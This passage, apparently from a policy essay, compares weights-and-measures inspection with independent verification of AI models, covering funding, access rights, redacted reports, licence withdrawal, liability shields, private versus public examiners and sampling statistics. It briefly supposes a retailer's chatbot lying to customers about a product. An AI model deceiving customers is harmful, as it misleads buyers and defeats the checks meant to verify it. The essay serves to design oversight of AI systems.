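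There are precedents for a compulsory fund. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and listed companies must fund the body that oversees their auditors. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. A compulsory fund needs legislation and an administrator that companies can't influence, and neither exists yet for AI.

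### Seeing, publishing and withdrawing

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could demand whatever unredacted records, system access and staff interviews it reasonably needed for its assessment. The developer could impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protecting secrets, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any important limit on what it saw. A certifier of the kettle retailer's chatbot would need similar rights over both the retailer, which holds the instructions and documents, and the developer, which holds the model's activations.

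The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If the US Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, a Commerce Department official could read the full report and rule on it. No outsider had that power when Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues would also give the full report to the body that licenses IVOs. They also propose a short public statement of what the IVO tested, the result and its limits. This statement is closest to what a customer needs from a certificate.

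Approval can be withdrawn from a product or from its verifier. A weights and measures official who finds a bad scale can reject it on the spot. An IVO could not reject a model this way, but it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer if an earlier favourable finding no longer held. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. None of this would apply to a chatbot that lied about an everyday product such as a kettle, so a certificate of faithful reporting would need its own withdrawal procedure.

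The rules for withdrawing a verifier's licence improved between drafts. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would have revoked the licence of any IVO whose verified models failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This could have happened even if the IVO had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The July bill protects an IVO that reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Both versions would also revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, departed seriously from its approved plan, or used methods that technology had made obsolete.

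Both would also shield a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might risk examining a frontier model. But the shield removes one of a private examiner's main reasons to be careful, so the regulator's willingness to revoke licences matters more. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

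### The case for private auditors

Private firms can pay more and hire faster than governments. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a public body that spent half a year recruiting a specialist would miss three releases. Private firms could also specialise, with some examining medical systems and others those used in shops.

Skilled examiners are scarce. Bramwell (2026) says in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Kalkar and colleagues find that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors, who share social circles and ideas about risk. Licensing more firms would not make this pool more independent if they all hired from it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing examiners with simulated cases hidden among their real work,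 much as inspectors test shops by posing as ordinary customers.

Fast testing can also be a sign of pressure from manufacturers. OIML warns that they push testing bodies to finish as quickly as possible, especially where those bodies compete with each other.

### The case for a public inspectorate

A public inspectorate doesn't need the developer as a client, so it can publish an unwelcome result without losing next year's contract. Legislation can also give it the power to enter premises, demand records and test a service without warning. These are strong advantages for a certificate meant to spare customers from having to trust the developer.

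The usual reply is that governments can't afford the staff. The June draft addressed this by letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation pay specialists up to the vice president's salary and lifting a limit of fifteen on certain expert appointments at NIST. That salary might still be less than a leading developer offers. A government may also cut the inspectors' budget or put political pressure on them, and such pressure is a more serious danger when they judge statements than when they weigh rice. For these reasons, Kalkar and colleagues would consider placing the licensing body outside government.

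Staffing is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, at least for the leading models. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks. At that rate, examining ten developers twice a year would take 550 person-weeks, or about twelve full-time examiners. An honesty examination might need several times as many people, but still far fewer than a national weights and measures service employs.

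The case for private firms is much stronger for retailers' chatbots. If a country had 100,000 of them and each took an examiner one day a year, the work would occupy about 450 people. Public inspectors could check the firms' work by sampling. If they thoroughly tested 299 chatbots picked at random from those that one firm had certified, and none failed, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of that firm's certificates were wrong.

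This also weakens OIML's objection about blame. An inspector who finds a bad pump can't go back and check whether it was already bad when it was last verified. With a chatbot, an inspector can compare the configuration in use with the signed record of the certified one. If the retailer has changed the instructions, the retailer has to explain the change. If nothing has changed, the inspector can repeat the private firm's test and see whether it should have found the fault.

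### Millions of scales and a few models

Weights and measures inspectors can judge a large batch from a sample, as the Slovenian inspectors did with 125 glasses out of 5,000. There are only a handful of frontier models, so an inspectorate should examine every one. It would sample each model's conversations, and the number it needs depends on the error limit, not on the number of users. The same 2,995 clean answers support a limit of 0.1 per cent whether a model has 10 million conversations a year or 10 billion.

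Each examination of an AI model can therefore cost far more than a scale inspection and still be good value. If a visit to a shop costs £100 and the scale weighs 50,000 purchases a year, the inspection costs 0.2p a purchase. A £5 million examination spread over 10 billion conversations costs 0.05p a conversation. OIML's principle of proportionality, that the cost of control should match its benefits, would support spending this much on a widely used model. It would not support spending £5,000 on a small retailer whose chatbot holds 20,000 conversations a year, or 25p a conversation. Small deployments need cheap, standard tests that rely on an earlier examination of the model.

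The small number of AI developers makes the conflict of interest worse. A private verifier with 3,000 shops as clients can fail one and lose only a tiny part of its income, but a verifier with three AI developers as clients would risk a third. This is another argument for a common fund or a public body.

Mistakes also do more harm, because a wrong verdict on a popular model affects everyone who uses it, while a wrongly passed scale affects one shop's customers. A second, independent examination is therefore worth paying for. If each examiner has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fault, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. The benefit may be much smaller if the two teams have the same training and methods, because they may miss the same faults.

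A threat to withdraw a model is less credible than a threat to withdraw a scale. A grocer whose scale fails can use another one, and the loss falls mostly on the grocer. Suspending a model that thousands of businesses depend on would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, and the developer knows that officials would hesitate to do it. Certifiers need smaller sanctions they are willing to use, such as removing the certification mark or barring the model from questions about safety notices.

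A developer can also replace a faulty hosted model for all its customers in a single update, whereas a manufacturer with a defective scale design has to find and repair thousands of instruments. If a certificate required the developer to keep the last approved version ready for use, an official could order a return to that version instead of shutting the service down. This would not work if the old version had the same fault, or if businesses relied on something only the new one could do.
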